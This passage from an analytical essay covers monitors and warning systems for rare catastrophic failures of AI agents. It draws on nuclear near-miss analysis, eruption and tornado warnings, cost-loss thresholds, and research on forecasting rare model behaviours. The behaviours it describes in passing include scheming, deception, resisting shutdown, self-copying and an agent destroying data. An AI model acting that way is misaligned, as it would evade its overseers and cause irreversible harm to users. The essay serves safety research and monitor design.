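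A stricter test would have an outside group invent failures and keep them secret until the builders had finished the monitor. This would remove much of the advantage of hindsight, but the test would still cover only failures that people can imagine.

### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe if something else had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses at nuclear power plants for decades. A review committee recommended this in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme to do it after the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was badly damaged in 1979.

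The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain events, and a contractor rules out about 85% of the reports using a fixed list of criteria. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage the plant's core. The analyst changes the model to match what happened and calculates how likely core damage was. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted.

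For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing, and if both fail, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. The probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 40,000. If one generator was already under repair, the probability is 1 in 2,000. The storm does no damage to the core in either case, but the second near miss is 20 times as serious.

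The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least about one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a simple count of near misses would not show.

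The NRC's list of older events gives some idea of how well near misses warn of a first accident. It includes 15 significant precursors at 13 reactors in 1977 and 1978. One occurred at the Three Mile Island reactor 11 months before the accident there. In another, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a pressure-relief valve stuck open, as a similar valve did in the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later. The other 12 reactors never had a meltdown, so the list would have been a good reason to worry about American reactors in general but would not have helped much in predicting which one would fail. The list is also retrospective, because the programme began after the accident.

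Accident records can in principle test these calculations, because the sum of correct probabilities over many years should be close to the number of accidents. The 15 probabilities from 1977 and 1978 add up to about 0.4, and more than three-quarters of that comes from one event at Rancho Seco in California. Even two years with many serious near misses therefore provide very little data for this test.

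Developers could use near misses to test a monitor for AI agents. At PocketOS, for example, only a backup at another site saved the data. Developers could collect many cases in which only one safeguard remained and count how often the monitor raised an alarm beforehand. The result would apply to catastrophes that began the same way but in which the last safeguard also failed.

Estimating the probability of that catastrophe would be harder. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of their plants, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose agent could cause irreversible harm. Even so, most of the nuclear models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. Yet the most serious precursor among those listed from the 1970s was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, with a calculated 40% chance of core damage.

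### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

An agent that has never misbehaved in testing may still have come closer to misbehaving on some inputs than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They can sample many responses or, with less computation, calculate the probability of one specific response.

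Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

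The table gives an invented example. The first two rows are measurements, and the rest are forecasts. The power of ten shrinks by a third between the measurements, from 6 to 4, so the forecasts assume it keeps shrinking by a third.

| Number of queries | Highest p expected | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67) | 1 in 460 |
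| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on sets of queries up to nearly a thousand times the size of those used to make them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts were far off. About a third underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake.

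They also applied the method to power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. These forecasts were fairly accurate but were about answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent would do during a real task.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were consistently too low for all 11 language models they tested.

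They explain that such errors can occur when the evaluation set lacks a rare, especially dangerous kind of input. In one experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and tested it with computer-generated prompts, about 1 in 300 of which were of an unusually effective type. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the small sample describes only the ordinary prompts, so it does not predict the jump in danger. Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold by retraining the model, but their training data included the rare type.

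Other researchers make rare failures more common during testing, then adjust their estimates to compensate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model. If this version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, each such response counts as one-thousandth of a case. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful response.

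In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the worst responses and generate variations of them for the next. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach the worst 1 in 10,000. They used this method to measure excessively long and repetitive responses, but they warn that the resulting probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often such responses occur in real use.

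All these methods require someone to describe the failure first, because the score measures how close an agent came to it. The forecasts also concern the agent's failures, so they don't show whether a monitor would detect them. A developer could apply the same extrapolation to a monitor's highest scores on harmless runs, but this would only forecast its false alarms.

### Lists of warning signs

Some organisations have instead listed behaviours they expect to see before people lose control of an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. Reports of these behaviours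 determine a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls and large-scale harm, with few ways to contain it |

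The institute reports no test of this scheme against outcomes, and it acknowledges that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. Without a case of lost control, nobody can have fully tested this list or any other like it.

The scheme would be difficult to test even on smaller failures. The institute writes that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in real use, so their presence alone cannot show that danger is increasing. The number of incidents may also grow just because more people use AI. The scheme gives no numerical definition of words such as "widespread", and no time within which loss of control should follow any level. Level 5 describes the catastrophe itself, so reaching it would not be a warning.

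Volcanic alert levels are similar scales, but researchers could check them against 194 eruptions because observatories had recorded when each level changed. In a comparable test for AI, researchers would define each indicator precisely and have reviewers rate many agents at fixed dates. They would then check whether agents with higher ratings caused more incidents, such as destroyed data, over the next few months. If they did, the indicators would be more credible, although destroyed data and loss of control may have different causes.

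## When is an unreliable alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying if the response is cheap compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose that acting on an alarm costs C and always prevents a loss of L, and let p be the probability of failure once the alarm has gone off. An operator who acts pays C every time. An operator who ignores the alarm loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the operator should act when

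p > C/L.

Forecasters call C/L, the cost of responding divided by the threatened loss, the cost-loss ratio. If an alarm is right 1% of the time and the threatened loss is $100,000, ignoring the alarm costs $1,000 on average. If pausing the agent while a person checks its next command costs $20, C/L is 0.02% and the pause is clearly worthwhile. If shutting down all of a company's agents for a day costs $50,000, C/L is 50% and the shutdown costs far more than it would save on average.

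Without a monitor, an operator can either always act or never act. A monitor improves on both policies only if the cost-loss ratio, C/L, lies between the probability of failure when there is no alarm and the probability when there is one. For the revised Whakaari forecaster, these probabilities were 0.064% and 8.1% per 48 hours. Someone with a ratio of 1% should therefore stay off the volcano only during warnings. At 0.01% they should never go, and at 20% they should ignore the warnings.

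*Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) calculates the value of forecasts of magnetic disturbances in this way, scoring a perfect forecast 100% and one no better than the long-run average 0%. The forecasts were least useful for the most extreme events. As the researchers raised the threshold for a disturbance, the forecasts' value fell and they provided a benefit over a narrower range of cost-loss ratios.

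A forecast that beats chance may still not be worth acting on. *Statistical tests for evaluating an earthquake prediction method* (2018), which discusses the Greek VAN predictions, suggests that once losses from false alarms are counted, many methods will prove "economically useless, but statistically significant". For example, an alarm that raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.01% to 0.1% is informative, but a city with a cost-loss ratio of 1% still has no reason to act on it, because the probability remains below 1%.

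A simple rule can also be hard to beat on this measure. *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) compared forecasts of high-gas days with a rule that assumes present conditions will continue. When both issued the same number of alerts, the researchers found no credible evidence that acting on the forecasts was worth more than acting on the rule.

### Actions that may fail and losses without a price

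If the action prevents the loss only with probability e, it saves epL on average, and the threshold rises to C/(eL). If a person recognises only half of dangerous commands, the threshold for the $20 pause doubles, but only to 0.04%. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) similarly separates the total damage from the part that an alarm prevents. An evacuation can save the people in a city but not its buildings, so the value of the buildings shouldn't count towards L. The paper calls pricing these terms "a difficult economic problem" that lies outside geophysicists' expertise.

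When people can't agree on a dollar value for L, an operator can calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify the action. At a probability of 1%, the pause is worthwhile if the loss would exceed $2,000, and the shutdown is worthwhile if the loss would exceed $5 million. People may agree that destroying a hospital's records is worse than losing $5 million without agreeing on how much worse.

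Treating an irreversible loss as infinite does not work, because any probability above zero would then justify shutting everything down without waiting for an alarm. But irreversibility does give two reasons to act at a lower probability than the simple rule requires. First, a company that a single failure would bankrupt cannot rely on the average savings from ignoring alarms, because it won't survive to collect them. Second, a pause leaves time to learn more, since the operator can resume the task later but cannot undo a deletion.

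The rule requires a probability, but a monitor for a new kind of failure usually provides only a score. Cheap responses are easier to justify with only a score. An operator can order the $20 pause if they believe the probability of failure exceeds 0.02%, but to order the shutdown they must be confident that failure is about as likely as not.

### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe faced this decision on a large scale. Earthquakes under the volcano La Soufrière had been increasing for about a year when it exploded on 8 July. Beauducel (2008) records that 25,000 people left voluntarily within days. France's president had demanded "zero fatality", which comes close to treating the loss as infinite. In mid-July the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff announced that there was no risk to the population.

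*The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) reports that by August earthquakes were about 200 times as frequent as in the preceding quiet years. One scientific report also described fresh glass in the volcano's ash, which would have meant new magma was near the surface. That report was wrong, but nobody established this until later. In mid-August, on the advice of other scientists, the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people for four to six months.

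The volcano produced 26 explosions of steam and old rock, but the feared magmatic eruption did not happen and nobody died. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of the evacuation at 60% of annual GDP per head, which presumably means 60% of the island's output for a year. That excludes uninsured belongings and livestock. The evacuation also reinforced a plan to move the banana port away from the town of Basse-Terre, whose economy never recovered from the loss, and it left a lasting distrust of science.

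Komorowski and colleagues describe a later analysis in which experts judged the evidence available at the time. It gave a probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption as of 31 August 1976, and 0.5 for no eruption. At a probability of 0.4, an evacuation is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent in an eruption is more than 2.5 times the cost of evacuating. That threshold was about one and a half years of the island's output. With 70,000 people near the volcano, it is defensible to judge that the evacuation was worthwhile.

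If only one in four magmatic eruptions would have reached the towns, the relevant probability falls to 0.1, and the loss would have to be at least ten times the cost to justify acting. The experts also knew how the crisis had ended, which may have influenced their estimates. Still, the decision was not necessarily wrong just because no eruption followed, since an event with a probability of 0.4 is more likely not to happen.

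### What are imperfect eruption forecasts worth?

Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026), who had earlier trained a forecaster on 24 volcanoes, report in *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting* that imperfect forecasts could reduce avoidable losses by 30–90%. They found that the most valuable alarm threshold was the one that minimised missed eruptions, rather than the most statistically accurate one. The best thresholds also fell within a fairly stable range across volcanoes and cost assumptions.

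The preference for catching eruptions follows from the cost-loss rule when the loss from an eruption (L) is much larger than the cost of responding (C). It would not hold if responding cost nearly as much as the eruption. The estimated savings are also only potential, since they come from hypothetical scenarios and retrospective analyses of the deadly eruptions at Whakaari and Ontake. At Ontake, the forecaster's many false warnings would have kept people away much of the time.

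*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that failures to warn have drawn lasting criticism, while later analysts judged the 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe justified. But many people there still think experts exaggerated the risk, so officials can face political consequences whether they fail to warn or raise a false alarm. The paper suggests presenting alerts as periods of elevated risk, as fire services do with fire-danger ratings, so that a day without an eruption does not look like a failed prediction.

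### Do people stop heeding warnings?

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next one. Tornadoes are a good place to look for this effect because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. However, casualty records do not show whether people had ignored the warnings.

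For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, such as sheltering. Yet people were largely unaware of the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they did not notice, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no such effect.

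*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey in the south-eastern United States, also found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than surveys. In one described by Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those whose computer aid gave nine extra false alarms, making 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt wrong, followed its advice moderately less often. In another laboratory study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a warning sound that was 80% reliable helped people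 spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when its only errors were in timing, but it did not help when its errors included false alarms.

People who deal with alarms all day may be more prone to fatigue than people who get a few storm warnings a year. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how engineers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, which leads operators to trust the alarms less, react more slowly and respond less often. The public may be more forgiving when it understands the reason for a warning. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) draw this conclusion from earlier research in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, written after hundreds of people evacuated parts of Wellington for a storm swell that did limited damage. They recommend public reviews after each event. Asking little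 of people may also help, as with Japan's earthquake advisories.

The cost-loss rule can include fatigue. If each false alarm does k dollars of damage to later responses, acting costs C + (1 − p)k on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + k)/(L + k).

If k is $80, the threshold for the $20 pause rises from 0.02% to about 0.1%. The evidence is too mixed to estimate k reliably. It is close to zero for an automatic gate, which isn't subject to fatigue, but could easily be larger than C for a developer who approves dozens of an agent's requests a day.

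### Responses short of a shutdown

An operator can do something between ignoring an alarm and shutting everything down. The table gives an invented example in which a failure would cost $100,000. The last three columns show the average saving after paying for the response, at three probabilities of failure.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Net saving at 0.1% | Net saving at 1% | Net saving at 10% |
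|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy of the data | $1 | 80% | $79 | $799 | $7,999 |
| Pause until a person approves the command | $20 | 90% | $70 | $880 | $8,980 |
| Stop the run | $200 | 95% | −$105 | $750 | $9,300 |
| Shut down all agents for a day | $50,000 | 99% | −$49,901 | −$49,010 | −$40,100 |

Saving a copy is the best single response at 0.1%, asking a person at 1%, and stopping the run at 10%. A monitor with several thresholds can therefore be useful even if it never justifies stopping the run. A saved copy makes a deletion reversible, provided the agent can't delete the copy too, but it doesn't reverse an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

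Other responses to an alarm suit other kinds of agents. Römer and colleagues mention switching a robot to a safe fallback or asking an expert to demonstrate the task, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues mention changing a software agent's strategy.

Asking a person helps only if that person is likely to do better than the agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule that an agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. In the example, the agent's expected loss at 1% is $1,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous commands reduces this to $100, so the $20 question is worth asking. If the reviewer approves everything, the loss stays at $1,000 and the $20 is wasted. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests raises a serious concern that its users approve everything, though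 it doesn't prove that they do.

### When intervening makes an agent worse

Correcting an agent partway through a task can also cause failures. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning message.

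On a set of question-answering tasks, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time on its own and 35–39% of the time with the critic. On harder assistant tasks, its success rate fell from 47% to 12–17% with the critic. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 percentage points on the question-answering tasks. In a simulated household where agents nearly always failed, the critic raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

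Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three numbers. Let p now be the share of all runs that would fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so the critic helps only when

p > d/(r + d).

In a 50-task pilot in the household simulation, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The failure rate was 89%, so the critic helped slightly. With the same r and d, the critic would do great harm to an agent that usually succeeds.

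Most of the damage on the question-answering tasks came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent often already had the right answer. A single rollback could make it abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search. Better predictions would not have helped much, since even when the researchers intervened only in runs they knew would fail, success rose by 4 to 8 points.

The critic's AUROC may also partly reflect task difficulty, because it combines steps from different tasks. One agent's success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with interventions triggered by the critic, and 49% with equally frequent random interventions.

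These failures were reversible. A catastrophe would cost far more, so preventing one could justify spoiling more runs. If a catastrophe has probability p and costs L, and a spoiled run costs V, the critic is worthwhile when prL exceeds (1 − p)dV. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a spoiled run costs $10, and r and d are the same as in the pilot. The critic would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe cost more than about $470,000. Developers can measure d on harmless runs before deployment, but they can't measure r for a catastrophe that has never happened. They also need to check that a disrupted agent doesn't switch to a more dangerous plan. That risk is a reason to prefer holding a command over telling the agent that it is failing.

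### Asking for help before a catastrophe

An agent could also ask for help without waiting for an outside monitor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor at any step. The agent never learns how risky an action was, only what the mentor would do. It therefore needs no examples of failure, which makes the theory unusually relevant to a first catastrophe.

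The theory makes three main assumptions. The mentor should almost always be safe, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x instead of the mentor's choice for x must change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most K times the distance between x and x′.

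The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, which sometimes asks the mentor at random so that it can learn. The agent also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check makes each one unlikely to be catastrophic. Over a long enough period, the agent's extra risk of ever causing a catastrophe approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

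Plaut and colleagues also prove that similarity alone is not enough. Suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 1,000 equal sections, and that knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. An agent that has asked about only a few sections must guess in the rest. With K equal to 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 4,000. If half its guesses are wrong, the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving 100,000 steps, although the mentor would certainly survive. The proof uses more sections as the number of steps grows, so an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps can never ask about enough of them.

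*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward when some mistakes are permanent. But the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, the upper limits on its extra risk and on the share of steps where it asks for help both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, this factor is 0.03 when n is 1 and 0.53 when n is 10. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask for help far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

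### Do the assumptions hold for a new danger?

The similarity assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which should carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far a situation is from past ones, not the full description, though they admit that detecting unfamiliar situations is "far from trivial".

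This defence depends on the distance measure, which would have to place deleting a production volume far from deleting a test volume, even though the two commands may differ by only a few characters. Developers can build in such distinctions for dangers they know about, but they may not know which small differences matter for a new kind of danger.

A safe mentor may also be hard to find. A person who has never seen a particular failure may approve the command that causes it, and the theory then allows the agent to be about as unsafe as that person. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no safe mentor exists. The remaining assumption is that the class of rules is known and learnable, which is reasonable for a narrow task but hard to check for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

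Developers can avoid relying on similarity by making an agent ask before every irreversible action, however familiar. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, so a run of 100 actions would prompt 0.8 questions on average. At $20 a question, that costs $16 per run. If one run in 10,000 would otherwise end in a $100,000 loss, the questions save at most $10 per run on average. Asking every time would save money only if the loss were above $160,000, or higher still if reviewers miss some dangerous actions. For smaller losses, a monitor would have to identify which irreversible actions are worth a person's time.
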